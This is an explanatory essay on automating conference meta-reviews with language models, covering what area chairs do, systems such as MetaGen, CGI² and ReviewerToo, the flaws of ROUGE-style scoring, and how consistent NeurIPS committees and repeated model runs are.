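# Should Conferences Use Automated Meta-Reviews? Consistency, Conflicting Reviews and Accountability

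## What does a meta-review do, and which parts of it could a machine do?

A meta-review is a short text in which a senior researcher weighs the reviews of one paper and justifies a recommendation to accept or reject it. Large conferences in machine learning and neighbouring fields depend on meta-reviews because researchers there publish much of their work at conferences, and no small committee could read every submission. The writer is usually called an area chair and handles a batch of papers. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gives much of this work to "senior program committee members". Program chairs rank above the area chairs, set the year's review rules and have final authority over the decisions.

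Language models, AI systems that generate text from text, can now turn the same reviews into something that reads like a meta-review. Whether conferences should let them do this depends a good deal on which task the model is given. Condensing four reviews into a page is a much smaller task than deciding to reject the paper, and understanding the difference requires looking at what the area chair does.

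### One paper, from submission to decision

A hypothetical paper presents a way to shrink image-recognition networks until they run on a phone. It includes a theorem bounding how much accuracy the networks can lose, and experiments on three collections of photographs. The paper is submitted to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), where it goes through the stages described in the conference's handbook for authors, reviewers and chairs (NeurIPS, 2026).

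Four reviewers, who do not know who wrote the paper, each fill in a form. They summarise the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and rate four *aspects* of it (quality, clarity, significance and originality) from 1 to 4. They then give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and score their own confidence.

Reviewer A gives the paper a 5 and is delighted with it but not very sure of the mathematics. Reviewer B gives it a 4 and would like to see the method tried on language models as well. Reviewer C gives it a 3 because it lacks a comparison with the strongest existing method. Reviewer D gives it a 2 because the proof seems to skip a case and the idea reminds D of an older technique. The average is 3.5, halfway between "borderline reject" and "borderline accept", so it doesn't help decide whether to accept the paper.

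Meanwhile, the area chair has chased the late reviews and asked reviewers to improve the thin ones. She reads all four reviews, considers the paper herself and writes an initial meta-review telling the authors which concerns matter most. NeurIPS introduced this step in 2026. The authors then reply to the reviews in a written rebuttal, with up to 10,000 characters per review, but may not upload a revised paper. They fill the gap in the proof and supply the missing comparison, which shows that their method is slightly less accurate than its rival but twice as fast.

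Discussion follows, first with the authors and then without them. Reviewer D raises the score to 4 but, once the authors can no longer see the comments, writes that the theorem still adds little. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes real reviewers who raised their scores just to end the exchange with the authors, and then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private. A person or machine that reads only the final scores will misjudge such a paper.

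The area chair revises her meta-review, recommending acceptance and stating whether the rebuttal met the concerns. If D's private remark influenced her, she must tell the authors that it did. A senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs, goes through her decisions with her to keep the standard consistent across batches. The program chairs settle the difficult cases.

### The jobs inside the text

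In that short document, the area chair has reported what the reviewers said, separated the critical concerns from the rest, settled disputes, judged the paper and explained the verdict to its authors.

Reporting looks like the most mechanical of these. The *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, written for ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the computational linguistics conferences, define a meta-review first of all as a summary of the reviews, the discussion and the authors' response. Even this summary requires some selection, since the "reasons to publish" should be contributions that the reviewers acknowledge, not just those that the authors claim. But the main difficulty is volume, because some exchanges between authors and reviewers are so long that ACL Rolling Review does not expect area chairs to read them in full. It asks them to read at least two author responses per thread.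 A language model can read the whole thread, which is probably its clearest advantage over an area chair.

Disputes are harder. Reviewers conflict, as the term is used here, when they give opposed judgements of a paper or of the same aspect of it. NeurIPS tells area chairs to judge a review by its quality rather than by the reviewer's stated confidence, which may be "more a measure of personality". ACL Rolling Review suggests asking the reviewers about the specific point of disagreement, and accepts that they may still disagree as long as the area chair understands why. With a position paper, lasting disagreement may even be a sign that the authors have raised something the field ought to discuss, and an area chair who simply averaged the opposed judgements would lose that information.

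Area chairs must then judge the paper itself. ACL Rolling Review wants them to state explicitly whether the strengths outweigh the weaknesses, and reminds them that as experts they need not average scores and summarise comments. NeurIPS expects them to know the papers well enough to argue about their technical content, and asks anyone inclined to overrule unanimous reviewers for a justification as thorough as a full review. The NeurIPS program chairs reported that in 2025 many area chairs argued, often successfully, for papers that reviewers disliked. They also reported that others found serious faults after the rebuttal that every reviewer had missed, which led the conference to reject papers with high ratings. But Arous, Kennard and colleagues found in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) that some area chairs mostly defer to the reviewers' consensus.

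Whether a machine could do the area chair's job also depends on what is being judged. In explaining their submission rules for 2027, the program chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) distinguished whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims from whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. ICLR regards the first question as mostly objective, though checking the evidence can take a huge amount of work, and the second as entirely subjective, a matter of a research community's collective taste. A gap in a proof concerns the first question, while whether anyone needs smaller networks on phones concerns the second and can't be answered by reading the reviews carefully if the reviewers haven't answered it.

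An incident at the same conference a year earlier shows that the job can go well beyond summarising. Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR (2026) described in its retrospective the threats and attempts at collusion that followed. The program chairs froze the discussion, reset all scores to their values before the rebuttal and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The overall relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was much the same as in earlier years, which the organisers took as a sign that the approach had worked. This is reassuring about the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the new area chairs guessed right about any given paper.

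Explaining a decision is a separate task from making it, because authors have to act on the explanation. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026) offers area chairs a template for rejections that starts with what the reviewers liked, then gives up to three major reasons against the paper, and then invites the authors to resubmit elsewhere if the work is promising. It advises area chairs against writing that a paper "does not pass the bar". Reasons from the area chair's own reading go in separate paragraphs, so that authors can distinguish them from the reviewers' objections. That separation would be worth keeping if a model wrote part of the text.

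### Sorting the concerns

The initial meta-review puts the remaining job, deciding which concerns are critical, out in the open. When the organisers announced the pilot in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), they expected most of these texts to fall into three categories:

- **Heading for acceptance.** All the reviewers are strongly in favour and have no substantial concerns. The area chair tells the authors to deal with the minor questions.
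- **Heading for rejection.** All the reviewers are strongly against, and the area chair shares their deep concerns. She tells the authors that only a gross misreading by the reviewers could change the outcome, and that pointing out further strengths will not.
- **Open.** The area chair lists the concerns that the authors would have to meet for the paper to have a real chance. The organisers expected this to be the most common case.

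The invented paper is open. Its area chair lists the gap in the proof and the missing comparison. She leaves out Reviewer B's wish for experiments on language models because she thinks they are irrelevant to a paper about photographs. She also leaves out the older technique Reviewer D mentioned, which she thinks has little to do with this one.

Her choices follow the organisers' examples. The organisers count a potentially incorrect proof or an important missing comparison as critical. They don't count an extra experiment that the area chair believes irrelevant, or a complaint about novelty with respect to a method she believes largely unrelated. These last two judgements depend on what the area chair believes. Given the same four reviews, another area chair who knew the older technique better might have put the novelty complaint at the top of the list.

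The list also limits her grounds for rejecting the paper. The authors may assume that they need not worry about anything she left off, and NeurIPS tells area chairs to be ready to accept a paper whose authors successfully answer every question on the list. The organisers say that an area chair who writes an initial meta-review is "effectively making a promise to the authors". She can still reject the paper if she and the reviewers find the answers insufficient, but rejecting it because of the older technique would break that promise.

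This makes the sorting awkward to hand to a machine, however well the machine reads. The list is partly a forecast of what would change the area chair's mind. A model may guess that well, but its guess becomes a promise only when someone with a part in the decision adopts it. And if the model leaves the gap in the proof off the list, the authors will sensibly spend their 10,000 characters on other things, and the paper may be rejected over a point that the conference had in effect told them to ignore.

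NeurIPS hopes that the final meta-review will then usually be a quick edit of the initial one. If so, a tool that drafts final meta-reviews will save little time there, because most of the effort will have gone into the sorting. Area chairs had ten days in July for that, according to the NeurIPS (2026) timetable for the evaluations and datasets track, which follows the same calendar as the main track.

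### Four degrees of automation

"Automated meta-review" can mean any use of a language model to do part of the area chair's synthesis. Its four degrees differ in how many of the five jobs the model takes over.

| Degree | What the model produces | Jobs it takes over | What the area chair still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | A digest of the reviews, rebuttal and discussion | Reporting | Sorts the concerns, settles disputes, judges the paper, explains the verdict |
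| Draft | The text of a meta-review, without a verdict of the model's own | Reporting and explaining, plus a first attempt at sorting concerns and describing disputes | Supplies the verdict, corrects the text, submits it |
| Recommendation | A proposed verdict, usually with reasons | All five, provisionally | Follows or overrules the proposal |
| Decision | A verdict that takes effect without an area chair's approval | All five | Nothing on the individual paper; the program chairs set the rules |

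An *assisted meta-review* is one that an area chair submits under her own responsibility after using a model. This is possible only at the first three degrees, because at the fourth no area chair takes responsibility for the verdict.

The five jobs are harder to separate in practice than in a table. A summary that opens with the gap in the proof and mentions the doubled speed in its last sentence already leans towards rejection, and any draft has to put something first. A tool may therefore do more of the judging than its label suggests, so it helps to check which of the five jobs a proposed tool performs.

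Conferences already have different rules on how area chairs may use AI. In 2026, ICML barred them from using generative AI in any form. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited help with the writing if the area chair discloses it and also submits her own original assessment. ACL Rolling Review permits help with language from tools that keep the material confidential. If an area chair there makes a wrong recommendation because an automatic summary missed something important, she is responsible for it.

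### The numbers behind the proposal

The case for automation starts with the growth in submissions. According to Arous and colleagues, ICLR received 490 submissions in 2017 and 11,603 in 2025, while AAAI went from 1,991 in 2015 to about 29,000 for its 2026 conference. Verma (2026) pointed out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the AAAI figure was roughly double the previous year's, and that the committee handling the papers tripled to 28,000 people. NeurIPS grew from 9,467 submissions in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025.

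The load on each area chair has risen much less than these totals because conferences have recruited more area chairs. NeurIPS had 1,663 in 2025, or about 13 papers each. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions and 1,634 area chairs for that year, almost twice as many chairs as in 2025, so the average fell from about 14 papers to 12. Authors withdrew many of those papers, and only 13,763 reached a decision, a little over eight per area chair.

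Experienced area chairs are in short supply. NeurIPS had to recruit more of its area chairs from self-nominated candidates, many of them new to the role, and the program chairs warned that recruiting on this scale makes decisions noisier. Area chairs also have little time. At ICML 2026, their discussion with reviewers closed on April 12, and meta-reviews were due the next day.

Recruitment of area chairs may not keep up with submissions for much longer. In an October post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 and shared a screenshot according to which the conference had received more papers than in all its earlier years combined. The figure is round and second-hand, but if it is right, the same number of area chairs as in 2026 would have about 37 papers each, and keeping the load at 12 would take about 5,000 area chairs. The reported increase came even though ICLR had newly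 limited each author to 20 papers, and authors submitting without a qualified reviewer among them to one.

Limits of this kind are the main alternative to automation. In ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), the editors and program chairs wrote that some cycles appear to have more good-faith papers than the system can handle. The association behind ACL Rolling Review is considering limits on submissions for the first time in its history.

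Verma reports that supporters of AI in peer review hope it will speed up the process, lighten the workload, and produce more consistent and less biased judgements. Arous and colleagues interviewed 27 area chairs in 2023, when models were much weaker than today's. These chairs also hoped for some relief from the mental load, but feared that a tool would amplify biases or misread the reviews, and that colleagues would rely on it too heavily. Organisers worry about confidential papers leaking to outside services. The ICLR program chairs find that current AI systems have poor taste in research questions, and hold that people should always decide whether a result is understandable and important.

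## How does a language model turn several reviews into one meta-review?

Researchers have been building systems that write meta-reviews since at least 2020, before chatbots were in common use. For an area chair who might use such a system, the most important design choices are how much of a paper's record the model reads and whether the model or the chair decides the verdict.

### Predict the verdict, then write

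In *MetaGen*, Bhatia, Pradhan and Pal (2020) described what they believed to be the first such system. MetaGen copies important sentences from a paper's reviews into a rough draft. A small language model, fine-tuned for this task, then predicts acceptance or rejection and rewrites the draft in new words. In *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this approach "extract-then-write". For the invented paper on shrinking networks, the draft might contain Reviewer C's complaint about the missing comparison, Reviewer D's about the proof and a sentence of Reviewer A's praise. The final text would turn these into a paragraph that leads to a verdict.

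In *A Deep Neural Architecture for Decision-Aware Meta-Review Generation*, Kumar, Ghosal and Ekbal (2021) observed that a chair decides on a paper before writing the meta-review, and writes it to fit that decision. Their network therefore predicts the decision from the reviews and then generates a meta-review. *Deep Transfer Learning Based Peer Review Aggregation and Meta-review Generation* (2024) also separates the two steps. Standard classifiers such as logistic regression predict acceptance, and a separate language model summarises the reviews. The submitted paper's title and abstract had little effect on the predictions, so the classifiers relied mostly on the reviews.

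When the verdict is predicted first, the text may justify it with reasons that played no part in the prediction. A classifier learns whatever features of past reviews correlated with acceptance, which could be a sound argument or simply a warm tone. For the invented paper, the writing step could then cite the gap in the proof to support a "reject" or Reviewer A's delight to support an "accept". Either paragraph would report real comments accurately, but it might not tell the authors what had decided the verdict. Area chairs can rationalise too, but program chairs can ask an area chair what changed her mind, whereas nothing in these pipelines guarantees that the stated reasons had any part in producing the verdict.

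### Reading the whole thread

A system that reads only the reviews will criticize a paper for a missing comparison even after the authors have supplied it. *Summarizing Multiple Documents with Conversational Structure for Meta-Review Generation* (Li, Hovy and Lau, 2023) therefore introduces PeerSum, a dataset that includes the discussion around the reviews of 14,993 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. For each paper, it contains the abstract, reviews, public comments, authors' replies and any further exchanges, arranged in a tree with each reply under the message it answers. The area chair's meta-review is the text to imitate.

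Their model, RAMMER, uses the tree to limit which words it relates to one another. A language model of this type normally relates every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input to every other token. RAMMER relates two tokens only if they are in the same message or in messages that the tree links, such as a review and the reply beneath it. A reply like "we have added the missing case" is therefore connected to Reviewer D's complaint rather than to all four reviews. During training, RAMMER also predicted the reviewers' ratings and confidence, the type of each message and the final decision.

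The tree and the extra prediction tasks helped only modestly. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to infer from a meta-review whether the conference had accepted the paper. It was right for 76.2% of papers when given RAMMER's meta-reviews, compared with 75.8% when RAMMER lacked the tree and 74.9% when it lacked the extra prediction tasks. One reason for the small gain may be that RAMMER could take in only 4,096 tokens, far fewer than current models can. These were split equally among a paper's messages, which averaged about ten. Each message therefore got roughly 390 tokens, close to the average length, so longer reviews lost part of their text.

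A second limit, which longer inputs will not remove, is that part of a meta-review cannot be traced to the thread. Ten volunteers marked the words in 60 real meta-reviews that they could trace to it. They traced about 80% of the words in ordinary cases, and about 73% where two reviewers' ratings were at least four points apart on a ten-point scale. The rest presumably came from the area chair's judgement, knowledge of the field or reading of the full paper. A model that has only the thread must leave that part out or make it up. RAMMER also handled disagreement poorly, acknowledging the conflict in only 8 of the 23 cases in which the area chair had done so.

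The public thread also leaves out the private discussion. Li and colleagues thought this mattered little, because conferences advise reviewers to amend their reviews if the discussion changes their opinion. But the NeurIPS reviewers who raised their scores and then criticised the paper in private did not follow that advice. A conference could give its own system the private comments, but outside researchers can't train or test a model on them because they have only the public record.

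### Drafting against a checklist

General chatbots made it possible to skip the training and simply give instructions. Zeng, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific Opinion Summarization*, assembled ORSum, a collection of 15,062 meta-reviews and 57,536 reviews from 47 conference venues, and used it to test a method called CGI² (checklist-guided iterative introspection). CGI² takes a general model, in this case GPT-3.5, through four steps:

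1. Extract and rank the opinions in each review, noting for each one the aspect it concerns, whether it is favourable and what evidence the reviewer gives.
2. List the paper's most important advantages and disadvantages, with the evidence and the reviewers who raised them.
3. List the points of consensus and controversy among the reviewers, again with evidence.
4. Write a meta-review from these lists, given the conference's decision to accept or reject.

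The model then revises its draft using a checklist. It checks whether the draft discusses the main advantages and disadvantages, whether it discusses the main consensus and controversy, whether it contradicts the reviewers, and whether it supports the decision. After each check, the model suggests improvements and rewrites the text to include them. The whole process can be repeated.

CGI² is given the decision, so it drafts meta-reviews but does not recommend verdicts. There is still a risk of rationalisation, because the model writes a justification for whichever verdict it receives, and the last question on the checklist prompts it to strengthen that justification. An area chair who entered "reject" because of a vague unease would probably get back a well-organised case for rejection.

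Three annotators judged texts for 50 papers whose average scores lay near the borderline. They found a clear recommendation, consistent with the comments, in 84% of the CGI² texts and 67% of the area chairs' own. Without the revision rounds, the CGI² figure was 48%. Both strengths and weaknesses were discussed in 98% of the CGI² texts, compared with 71% of the area chairs'. These are measures of completeness, which a checklist is good at producing. Zeng and colleagues found all the automatic methods weaker than area chairs at in-depth analysis, and the annotators judged only 79% of the CGI² texts free of invented content. Invention was most likely in the passages about consensus and controversy, which required information from the paper itself. Further rounds of revision also caused problems, because the model's suggestions were usually generic and after several rounds it no longer followed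 its first instructions.

CGI² also had very little input. It received the title, the abstract and each review cut to 300 tokens (the average review had 376), but no rebuttals. In one published example, the area chair notes that the reviewers were satisfied with the authors' feedback, while the CGI² text for the same paper recommends acceptance with a minor revision to address a reviewer's concern. The input did not show whether the authors had already dealt with that concern.

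### Asking a general model directly

The simplest design is a single prompt with the reviews pasted in. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used this design, giving a model all the reviews of a paper and asking for a final decision based on them. The prompt takes minutes to set up, so an area chair with a chatbot would probably try something similar on her own.

In *LLMs as Meta-Reviewers' Assistants*, Hossain, Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied how much the wording of such a prompt matters. They gave three reviews of each of 40 papers, submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023, to GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and LLaMA2, which have long been superseded. They used four prompts of increasing detail. An earlier version of the study, *Prompting LLMs to Compose Meta-Review Drafts from Peer-Review Narratives of Scholarly Manuscripts* (Karmaker Santu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), prints the prompts. The first is little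 more than "Using 3 reviews given below draft a meta review". The second specifies that the meta-review should include the core contributions, the common strengths, weaknesses and suggestions, and any missing references. The third sets these out as a list, and the fourth adds a request for the model to explain its answers.

Three models and four prompts produced 480 summaries. Ten judges rated each summary on the five points for both precision and coverage, for a total of 4,800 judgements. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, GPT-3.5 scored 0.71 for precision on the core contributions, PaLM2 0.70 and LLaMA2 0.55. On the common weaknesses, all precision and coverage scores fell between 0.46 and 0.59. The models were thus better at reporting a paper's contributions than its weaknesses, but area chairs need to know the weaknesses more.

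Moving from the first prompt to the second helped substantially, but adding more detail after that often didn't. The judges also rated each model as a whole, and GPT-3.5 scored lowest for usefulness, at 0.53, compared with 0.65 for PaLM2 and 0.63 for LLaMA2. Hossain and colleagues interviewed the judges about this reversal but could not fully explain it. The judges were co-authors of the study, although they did not know which model had written each summary. Each paper went to a single judge, so the scores don't measure agreement between judges. The researchers insist that such a summary should never replace a meta-review.

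A more practical problem with the longer prompts is that they define a "common" weakness as one that at least two reviews mention. In the invented paper, only Reviewer C noticed the missing comparison and only Reviewer D noticed the gap in the proof. A model that followed the definition literally would leave out both concerns on the area chair's list.

Newer models have not made long prompts clearly better. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) reran CGI² and the two most detailed prompts on ORSum with Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Two annotators then rated the texts for 104 papers on a scale from 1 to 5.

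| Method | Recognises disagreement | Resolves it | Grounded in the reviews | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third prompt | 2.57 | 2.78 | 3.41 | 3.71 |
| Fourth prompt | 2.43 | 2.51 | 3.68 | 3.62 |
| CGI² | 2.81 | 2.74 | 3.69 | 3.92 |

Asking the model for explanations tied the meta-review more closely to the reviews but made it slightly worse on the other three measures. Wang and colleagues' own method, which gives more weight to the better-supported of two conflicting opinions, did best on all four. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better with any of these designs.

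### How researchers score the results

Most of these studies compare the generated meta-review with the one the area chair wrote. ROUGE, the most common measure, counts shared wording. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with gaps between them. If the two texts have *g* and *r* words and share *m* of them, the usual ROUGE-1 score is 2*m* / (*g* + *r*), which runs from 0 to 1.

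Suppose an area chair wrote the first of these sentences and a model the second:

- The reviewers agree that the proof is sound and the experiments are strong, so I recommend acceptance.
- The reviewers agree that the proof is sound but the experiments are weak, so I recommend rejection.

Each has 17 words, and they share 14, so the model scores 28/34, or 0.82, despite giving the wrong verdict. ROUGE-L gives the same figure. If the model had written "Publish it: all four referees found the theory correct and the results convincing", the verdict and the reasons would be right, but the only matches would be "and" and two occurrences of "the", and the score would be 0.20. The methods that Wang and colleagues tested with Qwen3 scored between 0.21 and 0.28 on ROUGE-1, much closer to the correct paraphrase than to the near-copy with the wrong verdict.

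BERTScore was meant to do better by comparing meaning. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its context. The measure then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. "Referees" now gets credit for matching "reviewers". But "strong" and "weak" occur in much the same contexts, so they can look similar too, and averaging hides any remaining difference. The area chairs' meta-reviews in ORSum average about 142 tokens, and changing "accept" to "reject" alters only one token.

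Experiments show that automatic scores can differ from annotators' judgements. Zeng and colleagues tested LexRank, an older program that copies central sentences from the reviews. It scored higher than CGI² on ROUGE-L (0.433 to 0.199) and BERTScore (0.881 to 0.836), but annotators found a clear and consistent recommendation in only 16% of its texts. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, five methods using Qwen3 had BERTScores between 81.3 and 83.9 out of 100, while the annotators' ratings for recognising disagreement ranged from 2.43 to 4.56 out of 5. Kumar and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that measures designed for summaries do not suit meta-reviews.

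The classifier that Li and colleagues used would catch the reversed verdict in the example, but it can't tell whether the reasons are right. Other researchers have used a second language model to grade the text, with mixed results. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grades agreed poorly with their judges', and that it graded GPT-3.5, an earlier model from the same company, too highly. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o ranked the methods in nearly the same order as the human annotators did. The two findings are compatible, because a grader that is often wrong about single texts can still get the averages over 104 papers roughly right, but an area chair has to decide whether to trust a single text.

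Another problem with Zeng and colleagues' model graders is that the instructions to one of them repeated much of the checklist CGI² had used to revise its drafts. A high grade from that grader therefore partly reflects that CGI² had already revised its drafts to meet similar criteria. Comparing a generated meta-review with the area chair's is also a weak test if the area chair's is poor. When three annotators examined meta-reviews in ORSum, they found that only 20.7% discussed both the paper's merits and how far the reviewers agreed.

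### Which systems have read the paper?

None of the systems described so far reads more of the paper than its abstract, and better prompts can't make up for that. When Reviewer D says that the proof skips a case, a model that sees only the reviews can report the claim, point out that no other reviewer made it and judge how specific it sounds. If the model also sees the thread, it can add that the authors say they have filled the gap. But a precise, confident and well-argued complaint can still be mistaken, so the model needs the proof to check whether the case was missing in the first place.

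A few recent systems have access to the paper itself. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) is a chain of model-driven components that ends in a "metareviewer". This component summarises the reviewers' positions, assesses the rebuttal and tracks who changed their mind. It also checks the reviewers' claims against the manuscript and a summary of related literature, discards the unsupported ones and weights the rest by importance. The meta-reviewer in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gets the paper's source files along with the reviews. It must judge every point in every review for correctness, significance and sufficiency of evidence, and when it finds a point incorrect, it must argue in the reviewer's defence.

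| System | What the model reads | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGen | Reviews | The model's prediction |
| RAMMER | Abstract, reviews, replies and public discussion | The model, through the text it writes |
| CGI² | Title, abstract and shortened reviews | The conference's decision, supplied in advance |
| Prompts of Hossain and colleagues | Reviews | Not specifically requested |
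| ReviewerToo | Reviews, rebuttal, full paper and literature summary | The model |

Giving a model more to read doesn't always improve its judgement. ReviewerToo's component for merging reviews matched ICLR's accept-or-reject decisions for 81.8% of papers, against 75.1% for a simple majority vote of its AI reviewers. But rebuttals made those reviewers worse. The "empiricist" reviewer scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure of predictive success, without a rebuttal and 60.4 with one. A model wrote the rebuttals and could promise new experiments but not run them, so real rebuttals might have helped more. Models also wrote the reviews, so it is unclear how well the fact-checking would work in a dispute between human experts.

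This kind of fact-checking can be tested directly. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, lists MMReview, a benchmark that includes 238 cases in which a human reviewer's claim has been reversed. The model receives the altered claim and evidence from the manuscript. Without that evidence, it would have to guess from the wording.

A conference that adopted such a system would need to decide what happens to a claim that fails the check. ReviewerToo discards it. If the model misread the proof, Reviewer D's valid objection would disappear before the area chair saw the summary. If the system instead marked the claim as unsupported and showed the passage the model relied on, she could check the claim herself.

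## Are language models more consistent than human committees?

One hope behind automation is that a single model would treat papers more evenly than a thousand or more area chairs do. But consistency covers three properties, and a model can have one without the others. *Repeatability* is how often the same judge gives the same verdict when shown the same material again. *Agreement* is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same paper. *Validity* is how well the verdicts match the papers' merit.

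Perfectly consistent verdicts can still be useless. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers, 25 of which deserve acceptance, and gives them to a judge who rejects everything. The judge would reject all 100 again on a second reading, and a colleague with the same habit would agree on every paper, so repeatability and agreement would both be perfect. The judge would even be right about 75 of the papers, but the verdicts wouldn't help the conference find the 25 good ones.

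*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working on open research problems, had two models grade each submission four times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same overall grade all four times for 57.7% of submissions. GPT-6 Astra did so for 86.5% and became the benchmark's default judge. On some of the later criteria, Astra's verdicts never varied, partly because no submission passed.

A model can make consistent decisions just by accepting every paper. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, had two openly available models review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Working from the text alone, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. One of them then acted as editor, reading pairs of reviews along with the paper and deciding whether to accept it.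 It matched the conference's decision for 60.6% of the pairs, the same rate as a rule that accepts any paper with an average score of at least 6. Since even the clear rejections averaged about 7 from the models, that rule must have accepted nearly everything. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, but a newer model could also have high repeatability because it accepts nearly everything.

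### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who judges a paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back on the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. They split the reviewers between the committees at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. In total, 166 papers completed the process.

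The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they duplicated 10% of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The committees didn't know about the experiment. The submitting authors learned of it just before they received the reviews, and replied to each set separately. When the reviews went out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration.

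The two committees reached different decisions on 203 of these papers, or 23.0%. This figure may understate their inconsistency, because a selective conference rejects most of its submissions, and two committees will agree on many rejections even if they choose badly. Researchers with an accepted paper might prefer to know how likely another committee would have been to reject it.

This can be worked out from two numbers. Let *d* be the share of papers on which the committees differ, and *a* the share that each committee accepts. Every differing decision is a paper that one committee accepted and the other rejected. If both committees accept equally many papers, half of these cases, or *d*/2, are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. Dividing by everything the first committee accepted gives the share of its accepted papers that the second would reject:

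(*d*/2) / *a* = *d*/(2*a*)

In 2021 the committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, so *a* averages 22.7%. Using paper counts, *d*/(2*a*) is 203 / (206 + 195), or 50.6%. With different committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by each committee | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
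| Different decisions | 43 | 203 |
| *d* | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| *a* (average) | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| *d*/(2*a*) | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| *d*/(2*a*) if both committees drew lots | 73.8% | 77.3% |

The last row assumes a lottery, in which a committee rejects any given paper with probability 1 − *a*, whatever the other committee decided. Turnover between the real committees of 2021 was about a third lower than a lottery would produce.

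Some of the remaining disagreement is harmless, because many papers could reasonably go either way. In 2021, area chairs could mark a decision as one that the conference might move up or down. If disagreements over these borderline decisions count as agreement, *d* falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. However, Beygelzimer and colleagues also found 24 papers on which the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously.

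*d* can also be small when two committees accept mostly different papers. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that its committees chose for talks and other special attention, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25. They would have disagreed on only 48 of the 882 papers, but they would have had only 3 acceptances in common.

Both experiments measured agreement between different groups of people. Neither had the same committee judge the same papers again, so although repeatability is the easiest thing to measure in a model, the experiments provide no human figure to compare it with.

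### Running the same model again

In autumn 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland published a large test of repeatability in which several models reviewed 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reported that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was in the low thirties.

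Requiring ten identical scores is a demanding standard, though. If nine runs give a paper one score and the tenth gives another, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs still match, and if the runs split five against five, 20 pairs match. Assuming that no paper received more than two different scores, any two runs of GPT-6 Sol would on average match for between 76% and 91% of the papers. According to Voss, the ten scores also stayed within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of papers.

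A conference needs to know whether a change in a reviewer's rating moves a paper across the line between rejection and acceptance. This matters more to it than small changes in score, although Voss still considers a reviewer who gives a paper a 6 one week and a 7 the next to have failed at the most basic task. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) tested twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on submissions to ICLR 2027 while the conference was still reviewing them. On that year's form, ratings of 1 and 2 mean rejection, and 3 and 4 mean acceptance. Guo ran four of the models a second time on a sample of up to 24 papers. The verdict changed for one paper with Claude Opus 4.6, one with Claude Opus 5.5, three with Gemini 4 Hydrogen and five with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

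All four models changed a smaller share of verdicts than the 23% on which human committees differed. But a model can keep most of its verdicts and still reverse its acceptances. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 19 papers in the first run and accepted 16 of them again in the second. Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted only two papers in the first run. In the second, it rejected both and accepted a different one, so it repeated 21 of its 24 verdicts but none of its acceptances. With so few papers, this could easily be chance, but a conference testing a strict model should still look at *d*/(2*a*) as well as *d*.

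Yang's team and Guo tested reviews, which a model writes after reading the paper. A meta-review starts from reviews that others have written, and models might be more or less consistent at writing one. One of Guo's experiments is closer to meta-reviewing. Guo took reviews written by models, removed every score and every sentence about acceptance or rejection, and had models rate the paper from the remaining critique alone, twice for each critique. The two ratings agreed in 85 of 88 cases for a pair of Claude models, 91 of 96 for a pair of Gemini models and 94 of 96 for a pair of GPT models.

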